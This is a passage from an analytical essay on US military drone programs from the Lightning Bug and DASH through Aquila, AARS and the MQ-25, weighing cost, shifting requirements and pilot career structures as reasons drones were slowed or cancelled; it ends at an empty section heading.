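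With money from the National Reconnaissance Office, the Lightning Bug program produced a working drone in 91 days and a low-altitude version in about six months. After the Air Force moved the program into its normal purchasing system, improved models took about five years and reached Vietnam too late to matter. The outside money had sped up development partly because the program's backers didn't have to argue over cost, but those arguments are how other programs win allies. By the time the Air Force had to have them, the war was over and budgets were falling.

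### Armed drones and the plan for Europe

TAC wanted drones for a war against the Soviet Union in Europe, including some that could attack targets. *UAS Weapons*, a textbook chapter, lists bombs, early laser-guided bombs and Maverick missiles among the weapons that the Air Force tried on the Firebee late in the Vietnam War. In the war itself, the drones dropped only leaflets. The Air Force spent almost $50 million on strike drones in the mid-1970s. In 1975 it signed contracts for the BGM-34C, a new version with interchangeable noses for photography, jamming or attack. TAC planned to buy 145 of these drones.

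The methods that had worked in Vietnam were poorly suited to Europe. The DC-130s would have had to fly close to the front to launch the drones, and the recovery helicopters would have had to fly at 50 knots and 10,000 feet, where Soviet air defenses were deadliest. Although the drones carried no pilots, the crews that launched and caught them would have been easy targets. An enemy could also jam the drones' radio link.

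The drones also looked expensive to run. TAC estimated that a force flying 18 jamming sorties a day would need eight DC-130s and 25 helicopters, and running the unit would have cost $35.3 million a year. A wing of 72 F-4E fighters cost $25 million a year and could fly hundreds of sorties a day. The comparison is slightly unfair to the drones, because jamming wasn't the fighters' job, but each drone sortie cost many times more.

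In December 1977 Air Force and Army officers began a joint study of reconnaissance, and they recommended cancelling the BGM-34C. Only TAC, which had owned the drones for less than three years, fought the decision, and it lost. The Air Force put money from the program into spare parts, and in March 1979 it disbanded the drone group to speed up the EF-111A, a crewed jamming plane. It also cut its five-year budget for drone research from $500 million to $150 million.

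### How much the lack of supporters explains

The NRO lost interest in the drones because of satellites, which put no pilot at risk, broke no international rule, and by the 1970s could send pictures down almost at once. Satellites also took over the work of a high-altitude Lightning Bug variant that had collected radar and radio signals off Korea until 1975. President Nixon had already stopped drone flights over China in 1971, before his visit there. The drones lost their main source of money to satellites, but neither satellites nor the SR-71 could replace them at low altitude, because neither could photograph Hanoi from beneath the clouds.

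The drone itself navigated poorly. Its position error grew by about 3 percent of the distance it flew, and a low-flying drone had to pass within a mile of a target to get a useful picture. As a result, the drones photographed fewer than half of their planned targets before the ceasefire of 1973. A radio navigation system called LORAN greatly improved accuracy from 1972, but an enemy could jam its signals.

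Arms control probably came too late to decide the program's fate. The SALT II treaty, which President Carter signed in June 1979, counted air-launched unmanned weapon carriers with a range above 600 kilometers as cruise missiles. A single weapons test brought every vehicle of the same type under the limit, so the armed trials also threatened the reconnaissance version of the BGM-34C. Ehrhard writes that the treaty removed any doubt about what would happen to the program. Air Force planners must have known roughly what the negotiators were discussing, but the drone group was disbanded three months before the signing.

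Air traffic rules were a bigger obstacle for other drones. In the 1970s the Air Force developed Compass Dwell and then Compass Cope to watch the Warsaw Pact from high altitude for about a day at a time. They would have taken off from ordinary runways and climbed through civilian airspace, where international rules require aircraft to see and avoid each other. European controllers refused to clear Compass Dwell for regular flights, and those in Belgium and Germany doubted they could accept Compass Cope. The rules mattered less for a drone meant to fly behind enemy lines in wartime.

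Ehrhard was advising the Air Force's chief of staff when he published his study. He calls the service's hostility to drones a legend and concludes that the drones lost mainly because the alternatives were better. This is convincing for the BGM-34C, because more supporters might have kept the program going longer but couldn't have made a slow helicopter safe over Germany.

It is less convincing as a reason for keeping no drones at all. The Air Force was left with the RF-4C, a plane from 1964, as its only low-level tactical reconnaissance aircraft. General Charles Horner, the air commander in the 1991 Gulf War, was short of tactical reconnaissance and afterwards said the service should buy a cheap drone for the job. Crewed reconnaissance suffered too, since the Air Force never gave the RF-4C equipment to send its pictures to the ground in flight. Marsh thought reconnaissance, like radar jamming,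 was something commanders all asked for during a war and lost interest in once it was over. The Lightning Bug therefore lacked supporters partly because its mission did.

The U-2 too had depended on NRO money and moved to the Air Force in 1974. It did well there, and the Air Force bought 35 of an improved version in 1979, so outside funding alone evidently didn't doom a program. The U-2 had a better safety record than planners expected from a drone, could carry more than Compass Cope, and caused no trouble with air traffic controllers. But it also had pilots and an established place in the service, so its success doesn't show whether its merits or its support within the service mattered more.

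A weapon can also succeed without supporters in its own service if politicians want it badly enough. The Air Force resisted the air-launched cruise missile, which competed with the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger wanted the missile as a bargaining chip in arms talks, and Carter later chose it over the B-1. No one of that rank took a similar interest in the Lightning Bug after Vietnam.

### The destroyers' helicopter

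By 1955 an improved sonar let the Navy's destroyers detect submarines 8,000 yards away, but they could throw depth charges only about 200 yards. To attack, a destroyer had to close in on a submarine that might be aiming torpedoes at it. In 1956 the Atlantic Fleet's destroyer force proposed using a drone to carry a torpedo to the submarine. The proposal led to the Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter, or DASH, which was small enough for a destroyer's deck and could lift two torpedoes or a nuclear depth charge. Officers inside the ship steered it and released the weapon by remote control.

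Admiral Arleigh Burke, a destroyer officer who led the Navy from 1955 to 1961, pushed the DASH program hard. He was refitting more than 100 destroyers from the Second World War, and the drone would give them an air weapon that didn't depend on the carriers. It made its first unmanned landing on a ship at sea in July 1960. At that point, the officers who would use it also supported it.

Burke put DASH into service too soon. According to Marzluff, who relies heavily on earlier work by Ehrhard, the Navy cut the development schedule from seven years to three to keep up with the refitted ships. It also used a control system designed in the 1940s for target drones, which couldn't withstand conditions at sea. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results in *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* (1970) and recommended that the military not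 produce weapons while still developing them.

The Navy lost DASH drones at a high rate from 1963 to 1969, though Marzluff gives no total. It treated each crash as an aviation accident and held a detailed inquiry, which made captains reluctant to fly the drone. Their operators then got less practice and crashed more often. Such inquiries make sense when an aircraft has people aboard, but the Navy had wanted DASH to be cheap and numerous.

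In 1964 Admiral Thomas Moorer, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recommended a permanent training staff for DASH. Admiral David McDonald, the Chief of Naval Operations, agreed, but he asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara for extra posts and construction money rather than taking the posts from elsewhere in the Navy. He got neither. Like SAC ten years later, the Navy's leaders were willing to support a drone as long as they didn't have to give up anything they already had.

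Naval aviators knew more than anyone else in the Navy about keeping aircraft flying at sea, but they had little reason to save DASH because it belonged to the destroyer force. In June 1966 Vice Admiral Paul Ramsey, the Navy's deputy chief for air, told a Senate committee that crewed helicopters should do the job because "in robots, you can't build judgment". His argument was fair on military grounds, though crewed helicopters would also have given aviators a place on the destroyers. That December McNamara refused the Navy $31 million to repair the DASH fleet, citing heavier losses and poorer performance than expected. The Navy shifted the program's resources to ASROC, a rocket-launched anti-submarine weapon. DASH never used its weapons in combat, although some ships off Vietnam fitted it with a television camera to help direct their guns.

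The aviators weren't opposed to every drone. From November 1969, contractors launched Lightning Bugs from the carrier *Ranger* on more than 30 reconnaissance missions over Vietnam. The Navy soon stopped because it was losing too many drones and had trouble fitting them into the tightly planned work of the flight deck.

DASH had technical faults before it lost support, and with the same controls it would still have crashed even if it had been more popular. But better controls and regular practice could probably have prevented many of the losses. The Lightning Bug also started badly, and SAC sent a general with the authority and expertise to fix its problems. After Burke left, no one did the same for DASH. The lack of supporters therefore explains more of DASH's end than of the Lightning Bug's, though even a reliable DASH might have struggled to stay in service alongside ASROC.

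## Money: growing requirements and competition with crewed aircraft

The Army requested the Aquila, a small reconnaissance drone, and spent about $1 billion on it. The Pentagon still defended the program in 1987, after a test in which the drone completed only 7 of 105 missions. By then the program's cost per aircraft was more than seven times the first estimate, and the Army soon abandoned it. The Navy's carrier combat drone did well in trials, but it competed for money with fighters that had far more supporters, and the Navy chose a drone that would refuel those fighters instead.

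### Aquila's growing list of jobs

In February 1974 the Army began work on a drone that would carry a small television camera to look for targets beyond the next hill. Early trials showed that the idea worked, according to GAO's *Results Of Forthcoming Critical Tests Are Needed* (1984). In August 1979 Lockheed, the only bidder, won the contract to develop a version for the troops, and the Army expected the work to take 43 months.

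Besides looking over hills, the finished Aquila system had to fly by autopilot, find and identify individual targets, and mark them with a laser so that a guided artillery shell called the Copperhead could home in on them. It also had to help ordinary guns correct their aim, and to survive Soviet air defenses and jamming. The aircraft had to be light enough for four soldiers to carry, with a limit of 240 pounds, but by 1984 it weighed about 260.

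Some of these requirements conflicted. The Soviets could jam an ordinary radio link, so the Army commissioned a jam-resistant one. The new link delayed the program and degraded the television picture, which made targets harder to find. The television camera was useless at night, so in 1982 the Army added an infrared sensor, but the aircraft had room for only one at a time.

In 1983 the Army decided to launch and recover its Aquila drones well behind the front and pass control to crews further forward. This let it cut the planned number of aircraft from 995 to 548. It then screened some 80 suggestions for extra missions and chose several to develop, including relaying radio messages, intercepting enemy signals and jamming. GAO found $241 million in the plan for such enhancements and another $212 million for improvements not yet specified. Together with the infrared sensor, these made up more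 than half of the estimated research and development cost. The Army dropped the extra payloads in December 1984, so they can't explain Aquila's later test failures, which involved its basic mission.

The Army had also eliminated Aquila's funding earlier, for fiscal year 1982, which lengthened the schedule and added to the cost. GAO complained that year that both the Army and the Pentagon lacked commitment to the program, though by 1984 it thought their commitment had grown dramatically.

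The estimates below come from GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* reports of 1986 and 1987. The last column shows the total program cost, including development and ground equipment, divided by the number of aircraft.

| Year of estimate | Program cost | Aircraft planned | Cost per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $563 million | 780 | $0.72 million |
| 1982 | $2,015 million | 995 | $2.03 million |
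| 1983 | $1,935 million | 548 | $3.53 million |
| 1984 | $2,072 million | 543 | $3.82 million |
| 1987 | $2,025 million | 376 | $5.39 million |

The cost per aircraft rose about seven and a half times in nine years. These figures include expected inflation, so the real increase was smaller. The total cost hardly changed after 1982 because the Army kept reducing its order. Part of the reduction came from the new launch method and part from a 1985 decision to equip fewer divisions. But development costs don't shrink with the order, and they rose from $123 million to $868 million. Development alone came to $2.3 million for each of the 376 aircraft, three times what the Army had once expected to pay in total for each one.

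### Seven flights out of 105

Soldiers flew Aquila 105 times at Fort Hood, Texas, in early 1987. For a mission to succeed, they had to launch on time, complete the flight, find the targets, direct artillery at them and recover the aircraft. They did all of this on seven flights, or 7 percent. Because failing any one step meant failing the mission, even the Army's own criteria for the separate steps, taken together, required an overall success rate of no more than 24 percent, GAO calculated.

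Aquila's results on the individual steps varied widely. Once in the air, it completed 84 percent of its flights, above the required 70 percent, and 10 of the 12 Copperhead shells it directed at stationary targets hit them. But only 36 of the 105 launches took place within an hour of the order. The Army's evaluators raised the count to 53 by discounting delays carried over from earlier missions. The operators detected 15 percent of the groups of armored vehicles in the search area, a job test officials compared to searching through a soda straw.

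The Pentagon called GAO's criticism "unduly harsh" and blamed most of the problems on the troops' lack of experience with the system. More training would probably have helped with the search, as test officials believed, but it could not have fixed the launcher or enabled the camera to see through camouflage. The test may even have overstated the drone's performance, because the success rate did not account for enemy fire, and a simulated air defense weapon had locked on to the aircraft.

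In 1984, the Army compared Aquila with seven other drones it could have adopted instead. Some could fly for nine hours and carry 150 pounds, while Aquila could fly for three hours and carry 60 pounds. The Army estimated that adapting one of the alternatives would cost $105 million more than finishing Aquila and take two years longer. GAO reworked the Army's data and put the differences at $99 million and one year. It also criticized the Army for leaving out production costs, which appeared to be lower for the alternatives.

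The Army's more serious mistake was keeping requirements that no longer applied. Because frontline artillery units move often, it had wanted soldiers to be able to carry Aquila and catch it in a net. It kept both requirements after moving the launch sites to the rear, where a larger drone could have landed on a runway. The longer flight to the front also left Aquila only one to two hours over its targets.

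None of this looks like resistance, except perhaps the lost year of funding. Aquila had seven project managers in eight years, but the Army's leaders stayed with it longer than the results justified. Congress then withdrew its support and ordered the Pentagon to put drone funding into a single account.

### Cheaper drones, and a joint office

Pioneer, a drone of partly Israeli design, shows what the services could get by asking for less. The Navy wanted it quickly, to spot targets for battleship guns and to serve the Marines, and skipped the usual development phase. In testimony to Congress, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, GAO official Louis Rodrigues (1997) put the original purchase at $87.7 million for nine systems of eight aircraft each. He said Pioneers soon began crashing because of interference from ships' electronics and the difficulty of recovering them at sea, and the Navy spent another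 $50 million to make them minimally useful. The total comes to about $1.9 million per aircraft, a little over a third of Aquila's final figure. Pioneer never met all its requirements, but the Navy and Marines used it in the 1991 Gulf War, Somalia and Bosnia.

The new account led to a joint drone office in 1988, but central control didn't solve the problem. The office's first drone, Hunter, was to send pictures from 200 kilometers away by relaying them through a second Hunter. The relay worked on only 4 of 11 test flights, and the system was too bulky to fit in the planned number of transport planes. Its estimated cost had risen from $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion by the time the Pentagon ended the program in January 1996.

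The Air Force and the Navy had already failed with a jet drone meant to supplement aging reconnaissance planes such as the RF-4C. The Navy designed the aircraft, and the Air Force designed the cameras and data link. The estimated cost of developing the Air Force's equipment more than doubled, to $346 million, and the prototype of that equipment was too big for the space the Navy had left for it. The Pentagon cancelled the drone in 1993 as unaffordable.

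The eight drone programs that Rodrigues reviewed cost more than $2 billion in total, and by 1997 the services had fielded only one of the drones. His first lesson was that "the more you ask a UAV to do, the harder it becomes to build." He also warned that a drone sold as ready-made often needs expensive further work, as Pioneer did. Even a simple drone can therefore lead to an expensive program, though Pioneer's problems cost much less to fix than Aquila's.

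### AARS: a drone with too many sponsors

The secret stealth drone that the Air Force and the NRO gave up in 1992, under the cover name Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System (AARS), had the same problem on a far larger scale. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that moved by road. Satellites could observe any one place only briefly, so American planners wanted an aircraft that could follow the missiles for hours.

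AARS was supposed to take off in the United States, fly undetected above 70,000 feet over the Soviet Union and send back pictures by satellite, even during a nuclear war. Ehrhard cites reports of a 250-foot wingspan, 40 hours over the target area and a plan to buy eight aircraft for $10 billion. That is $1.25 billion each, compared with Grant's more cautious figure of over $500 million. The figures may differ because there were two designs, a large one meant to do everything and a smaller one with fewer jobs.

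David Kier, the last manager of the AARS program, had to satisfy several military and intelligence agencies with different requirements to keep it funded. He told Ehrhard that by the end AARS "had to do everything but milk the cow". In 1990 the NRO's director reported that the steering group represented too many different interests and had no effective way to act on a consensus. The equipment was also so secret and valuable that losing even one aircraft over hostile territory was unacceptable. Air Force officials, uneasy about an aircraft that nobody would control from moment to moment, reportedly insisted on a pilot aboard the prototype and a removable two-seat cockpit for the final version, even though a drone had been chosen partly to avoid risking pilots.

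AARS had plenty of sponsors, unlike the Lightning Bug in its last years, but their support was shallow, and they could add requirements without having to provide all the money. When the Soviet Union collapsed and Strategic Air Command closed, the Air Force withdrew its funding.

Ehrhard contrasts AARS with two other expensive Cold War projects that survived, the B-2 stealth bomber and the Milstar communications satellite. Powerful groups within the Air Force supported both. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the B-2 was already in production and AARS had not yet entered full-scale development. And although the B-2 survived, President George H. W. Bush cut the planned fleet from 75 to 20.

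Robert Gates, who ran the CIA in 1992, complained years later that the Air Force wouldn't share the cost of "a vehicle without a pilot". The preface to Ehrhard's study suggests that Gates may have been referring to AARS. If so, he didn't mention that each aircraft would have cost over $1 billion, a price the Air Force might well have refused to pay for a crewed reconnaissance plane in 1992.

### Global Hawk against the U-2

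Pentagon officials responded to AARS by splitting its mission between two cheaper drones, the stealthy DarkStar and the non-stealthy Global Hawk, and setting a price goal of $10 million per aircraft. Designers could sacrifice any other feature to meet it. Ehrhard thinks neither drone could have met the goal. Pressure for a bigger, more expensive drone also came from outside the military. Ehrhard describes how members of Congress, led by Norman Dicks, who had Boeing as a constituent, pressed for a return to something closer to AARS.

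After Global Hawk went into service, the Air Force ordered a larger version with more sensors, and its costs rose. It also competed with the U-2, a crewed aircraft that already did much the same work. In January 2012 the Air Force proposed to retire the Global Hawks it had bought for this role and keep the U-2, because the drone hadn't produced the savings it expected, but Congress refused. Two years later the Air Force asked to retire the U-2 and keep the drone, whose operating costs had come down, and Congress resisted that too.

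If the Air Force had been determined to protect its pilots' jobs, it probably would not have offered to retire the U-2. Budget pressure explains the dispute better, since the Air Force wanted to pay for only one of the two aircraft and changed its choice as costs changed. Still, the U-2 made Global Hawk harder to justify, because the drone had to be not only worth its cost but also a better value than a crewed aircraft the Air Force already owned.

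### Congress asks for a third

Congress wanted drones to take over much more dangerous work than reconnaissance, including deep strike, which means attacking targets far inside enemy territory and was the work of bombers and long-range fighters. The *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), which became law on 30 October 2000, set a goal in section 220 for the armed forces to field unmanned, remotely controlled technology. A third of the operational deep-strike fleet was to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015.

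Congress put $146 million toward the effort that year, about a sixth of what the Army spent developing Aquila. Section 220 set a goal and didn't order the services to buy anything, though people often call it a mandate, as does *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD*, a press release from Kairos Autonomi, which sold kits for turning vehicles into robots. According to the company, Congress asked for progress reports in 2006 and 2008.

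As of 2010, the deep-strike fleet had no unmanned aircraft. The Air Force had armed Predators and Reapers, but they were slow and easy to shoot down, so they were suited only to undefended airspace. Even counting these drones, the unmanned share of the whole Air Force fleet had levelled off at 6 percent by the 2021 budget, according to *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2021*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

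The services had no unmanned ground combat vehicles in regular use by 2015 either, though they had thousands of small robots for jobs such as bomb disposal. Before the deadline, Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, acknowledged that the Army would fall well short of the target. She called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*.

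Congress's percentage goal made no one responsible for meeting it. No service had to give up a crewed program to make room for drones, and no combat drone was ready to buy in 2000. Congress had more success when it added money for the Predator, which was already flying.

### The combat drones

The deep-strike goal depended mainly on two families of jet drones. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, had Boeing build two small X-45As in the early 2000s. The two aircraft practiced working together to find and attack simulated missile sites with little human direction. Boeing then designed a larger version, the X-45C, to carry about as many weapons as an F-35 fighter and strike targets over 1,300 nautical miles away without refueling. Northrop Grumman worked on the X-47 for the Navy. In 2003 the Pentagon combined these efforts as the Joint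 Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS).

The joint program lasted until 2006, when the Air Force left and turned to plans for a new long-range bomber. The official explanation was that the Air Force and the Navy needed different aircraft. This is plausible, since a carrier drone, unlike a land-based bomber, has to be small and strong enough for a ship's deck.

*Winged Luddites* (Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch, 2022) reports another reason, given by an unnamed Boeing employee. The employee said Boeing had heard that its X-45 drone threatened to be too good and would disrupt efforts to keep the F-22 and especially the F-35 "sold". The story is believable because the services had far more at stake in the F-35 than in the X-45. But it comes from a single employee of a company that had just lost the drone program and had earlier lost the contest to build the F-35.

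The Navy continued with the X-47B, a tailless demonstration aircraft. It landed on the carrier *George H. W. Bush* in July 2013 and refueled from a tanker plane in 2015, both times with no one steering it. No unmanned aircraft had done either before, and carrier landings are among the hardest things a naval pilot does. The X-47B was built to show that a drone could operate from a carrier, and it did. But it had no combat sensors and never released a weapon, so it didn't show whether a carrier drone could fight.

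A separate program, Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS), was meant to supply the aircraft for regular squadrons. The Navy wanted a drone that could watch large areas for many hours and carry a few weapons, mostly where air defenses were weak. Several members of Congress wanted a stealthy bomber that could get through Chinese defenses. The two sides argued over the requirement for years, and in early 2016 the Pentagon dropped UCLASS in favor of an unmanned tanker, later named the MQ-25 Stingray. Boeing won the contract in 2018.

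The drone's own supporters therefore contributed to UCLASS's problems, as they had to AARS's. They asked for more range, stealth and weapons, which improved the aircraft on paper but made the Navy's modest version harder to approve.

### "Winged Luddites"

Spataro and colleagues accuse the leaders of naval aviation of acting much like the Luddites, English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s because the machines threatened their living. The writers say these leaders hold drones back through cautious studies, small steps and deliberately limited designs, and so keep the crewed fighter at the center of the carrier's air wing. Their criticism comes from inside the field, since two of them flew in F/A-18 Super Hornets, the Navy's main carrier fighter, and the third had commanded a drone squadron.

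The MQ-25 is their main evidence, because as first designed it carries neither weapons nor reconnaissance equipment. They quote Representative Rob Wittman's complaint that the Navy had given up a strike drone for a "far less capable" tanker. They also point out that aviators made up 26 percent of the Navy's admirals in 2015 and held many of its top commands. Aviators also run the staff office that decides which aircraft the carriers need, so that share probably understates their influence on this question.

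The Navy's case for the tanker starts with cost. A drone able to survive near modern air defenses needs stealth, good sensors and enough size to carry fuel and weapons, and it would probably have cost about as much as a fighter. A cheaper drone would have been limited to lightly defended areas, where the Navy had other ways to watch and strike targets. The Navy had long planned to expand its drones' role in stages. Sample's *Pentagon Plans Heavy Investment in UAV Development*, an early account from the Pentagon's press service, reported that the X-47 would begin with surveillance and might one day become a strike aircraft.

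The carriers also lacked a dedicated tanker. After the Navy retired the S-3 Viking in 2009, Super Hornets had to refuel other Super Hornets. Army Recognition's *US Navy's first representative MQ-25A Stingray tanker drone completes first flight* notes that they use the same refueling pod as the MQ-25. Every fighter on tanker duty is unavailable for combat and uses up part of its limited flying life. An unmanned tanker frees those fighters for combat and extends the range of the rest.

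*Winged Luddites* replies that the MQ-25 tanker isn't enough, because China's DF-21 and DF-26 missiles can hit a carrier from further away than its fighters can strike, even with the tanker's help. If that is right, a better tanker solves the Navy's everyday problem but not its most dangerous one. The Navy could answer that in 2016 nobody had shown that a drone could fight on its own if an enemy jammed its radio link. The article cites studies in which groups of drones stayed effective after losing 90 percent of their communications, and a simulated dogfight contest in which an AI program beat a human pilot five to nothing. These results came from simulations, but they were good reasons to fund a realistic trial.

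Grant compared ten Air Force and Navy drone programs and found that the services adopted drones when they had a specific military gap to fill and steady funding, and that beliefs about flying mattered less. The tanker fits this pattern well. But the people who run a service also decide what counts as a gap. Officers who see the fighter as the center of the air wing will quickly notice that it is short of fuel, but may be slower to ask whether something else should do its job.

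Cost and a shortage of tankers gave the Navy good reasons to buy the MQ-25, but they don't fully explain why it wasn't also developing a strike drone. In 2022 it was planning a new crewed fighter for the same dangerous airspace, so it was willing to pay for long-range strike in some form. Such a double standard can indicate resistance, though the case would be stronger if the Navy had refused to test an armed drone that was ready to fly.

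The choice also suited both sides of the argument inside the Navy, because the MQ-25 puts a drone on the carrier without taking a mission that fighter pilots want to keep. The Air Force is taking a similar approach with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones intended to fly alongside crewed fighters.

Even the easier job has taken a long time. In 2022 the Navy expected to approve the first small production batch in 2023 and have the MQ-25 ready for service in 2025. The first production-standard aircraft was later scheduled to fly by the end of 2025, but it first flew on 25 April 2026, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy's MQ-25 Stingray Completes First Flight* (2026). Approval for the first batch came in May 2026, about three years late. Lobeda (2026), in *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*, wrote that the Navy expected to order three aircraft that summer.

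The aircraft had made a second flight by 10 July, managing its own engine and flight controls while operators sent commands from the ground, according to Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (2026). The Navy requested funding for three aircraft in fiscal year 2027 and planned for 29 over its multiyear budget, the defense publisher Janes reported. Thirteen years after the X-47B's first carrier landing, the Navy was still testing its first drone for regular carrier squadrons. Supporters of the small first step can argue that a strike drone would probably have taken even longer, though critics can reply that the Navy has never pushed a carrier drone as hard as it pushes its fighters.

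## Pilots' identity and careers

Pilots run the whole Air Force, whereas aviators run only one part of the Navy. As of 2013, only pilots had ever led the Air Force. *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Spinetta, 2013), by an Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites a 2001 study in which fighter pilots held 67 percent of the four-star generals' posts but made up 5.3 percent of the force. Even generals who didn't dislike drones could hold them back, because pilots became generals by commanding flying units, and a pilot who moved to drones left the cockpit.

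### The way to the top

In practice a pilot had to command a wing before becoming a general. Spinetta read the official biographies of the serving generals and found only one pilot who had not done so, a physician who had run a medical group. In 2013 fighter pilots had 26 wings to compete for, while drone pilots had only the one at Creech. Its commander oversaw eight squadrons, compared with two or three in a normal fighter wing. When the Air Force formed more drone squadrons, it put them under wings that mainly flew bombers, fighters or special operations aircraft, and the commander normally came from the people who flew those aircraft.

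Career drone pilots couldn't compete even for command of the wing at Creech. For the October 2012 selection board, candidates needed at least 50 hours in the past seven years in a category of crewed aircraft, such as fighters. Officers who had flown only training planes in that time could compete, but those who had flown only drones could not. The Air Force had concentrated its drones at Creech so that it could expand quickly during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which reasonably explains the shortage of drone wings. The flying-hours rule is harder to defend, because it excluded the officers with the most drone experience.

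Spinetta compares drones to the ballistic missiles of the 1950s. General LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, said missiles would become reliable only after long experience in the field, but he ranked them last in his command's budget, so they had little chance of getting that experience. General Thomas White, the vice chief of staff, overrode him in 1954 and made the Atlas missile the Air Force's top research priority. White wasn't a bomber pilot and had spent much of his career as an attaché. LeMay later backed reconnaissance drones, which took no work away from his bombers, so he evidently didn't object to all unmanned aircraft.

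### Two services, nearly the same aircraft

The Army's Gray Eagle is a later relative of the Air Force's Predator, from the same manufacturer. Scharre (2014), in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, calls the two "virtually indistinguishable" to a layperson. Comparing how the two services use them therefore comes close to a controlled experiment on how a service's self-image affects its use of drones.

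| | Air Force Predator | Army Gray Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Who flew it | Officers qualified as pilots | Enlisted soldiers |
| Where they sat | Mostly in the United States, with a small crew near the war for takeoff and landing | In the war zone |
| Controls | Stick and rudder in a mock cockpit | Keyboard and mouse |
| Takeoff and landing | By hand | Automatic |
| Aircraft per operator | Normally one | Two, from a control station due in 2015 |

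Army operators needed no cockpit experience. The Register (2009) described them as fully qualified technical specialists who had never flown an ordinary aircraft. The Army sees itself as a ground force, so it lost nothing by letting a computer do the flying.

The Army's self-image made its drone operations less efficient. Because operators went to war with their aircraft, the Army needed about two more at home for each one deployed. In 2011 an internal Army study, which the Defense Secretary's office had ordered, confirmed that remote operation was more efficient. Soldiers between deployments could have flown extra missions by satellite from the United States at little cost, but the Army didn't take this up. Scharre attributes this to soldiers' view that going to war is part of being a soldier. He also cites rivalry between the services, because the Army feared losing its drones to the Air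 Force if it flew them as the Air Force did.

The Air Force accepted remote flying but was reluctant to let one person control several drones. Some officers regarded such aircraft as "out of control". In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million toward better technology for multi-drone control, and according to Scharre the Air Force still hadn't complied four years later. Early experiments had overloaded crews, which was a good reason for caution, but the money was meant to fix that problem. Refusing to fund a fairly cheap improvement looks more like resistance than doubt about military value. However, Scharre worked on drone policy in the Defense Secretary's office until 2013, so he was close to one side of the dispute.

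### Landing by hand

The services' disagreement over automatic landing left more evidence, in the form of accident figures. According to GCN (2009), a trade publication, the Army's system uses a ground radar to track a transponder on the drone and measure how far the drone has strayed from the correct descent path. Software then corrects its speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushes the drone outside set limits, it climbs away and tries again. The manufacturer of the Shadow, a smaller Army drone, said that the Shadow had flown more than 100,000 missions with this system and that the system had caused very few landing accidents.

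Air Force pilots landed the Predator themselves over a short-range radio link. The general in charge at Kandahar told GCN that landing a Predator in a crosswind at the end of a mission, with little fuel left, was almost like flying a paper airplane.

In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, said the Air Force had budgeted nothing for automatic landing on the Predator. It had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in serious accidents. The Pentagon attributed 36 percent of these losses to human error. Fifteen percent of the accidents happened during landing, so automatic landing alone could have saved only about ten aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Young expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to reduce losses by a quarter.

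The magazine also reported that a Pentagon spokesman later traced many of the human errors to problems with the ground stations. He had no Army data, so in 2009 no one at the Pentagon could show that the Army's drones were safer. Malenic's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* reported that an Air Force officer responded to Young that the service would eventually add automatic landing to its large drones.

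Later figures make the landing method look less important. The table counts "Class A" accidents, which destroy an aircraft, kill or permanently disable someone, or cost more than a set amount. For the Predator, it counts aircraft lost instead.

| Aircraft | Landing method | Period | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Predator | By hand | Fiscal years 2001–2005 | 14.2 aircraft lost per 100,000 hours |
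| Army Gray Eagle | Automatic | 2011–2017 | 35 Class A accidents, roughly 7 to 9 per 100,000 hours |
| Air Force Reaper | Mostly by hand | Fiscal year 2017 | 4 Class A accidents, 1.4 per 100,000 hours |
| Air Force Global Hawk | Automatic | Fiscal years 2012–2017 | 1 Class A accident |

The Gray Eagle count comes from C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018), which gives flying hours for four of the seven years. The rate in the table is based on an assumed 50,000 to 77,000 hours in each of the other three. The Reaper and Global Hawk figures are from Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011*. The Air Force used automatic landing on the Global Hawk, so it didn't object to the technology on every drone.

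The Gray Eagle had a better safety record than the early Predator but a much worse one than the Reaper, which pilots mostly still landed by hand. The engines probably explain part of the difference, since the Reaper has a turboprop while the Predator and Gray Eagle have piston engines. Engine trouble apparently caused at least 11 of the Gray Eagle's 35 worst accidents, another seven involved a lost radio link, and three aircraft flew into mountains. An automatic landing system would not solve any of these problems.

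A fleet's age also affects its accident rate. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018), the source of the Predator's loss rate, notes that accident rates usually fall as crews and mechanics gain experience with an aircraft. The A-10 attack plane lost only 1.6 aircraft per 100,000 hours in the same five years, but it had already flown nearly 4 million hours by then, while the Predator had flown fewer than 20,000. The paper cites an earlier study that found the Predator's accident rate similar to that of the crewed F-16 fighter in its first years.

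The Gray Eagle's accident record, by contrast, got worse. It had two accidents of all kinds in about 55,000 hours in 2011, and 12 in about 77,000 hours in 2017. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that accident rates for the Gray Eagle and the Shadow rose again in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. Poor training may be one reason. A March 2015 Army review found that most drone pilots in certain units hadn't completed their basic training tasks the year before, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). Army drone pilots told the auditors they spent much of their time on lawn care, cleaning and guard duty, according to Fox News' *US Army, Air Force need better drone training, report says*. A service that doesn't think of its drone operators as aviators may find it easier to assign them other duties.

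### Did drones need trained pilots?

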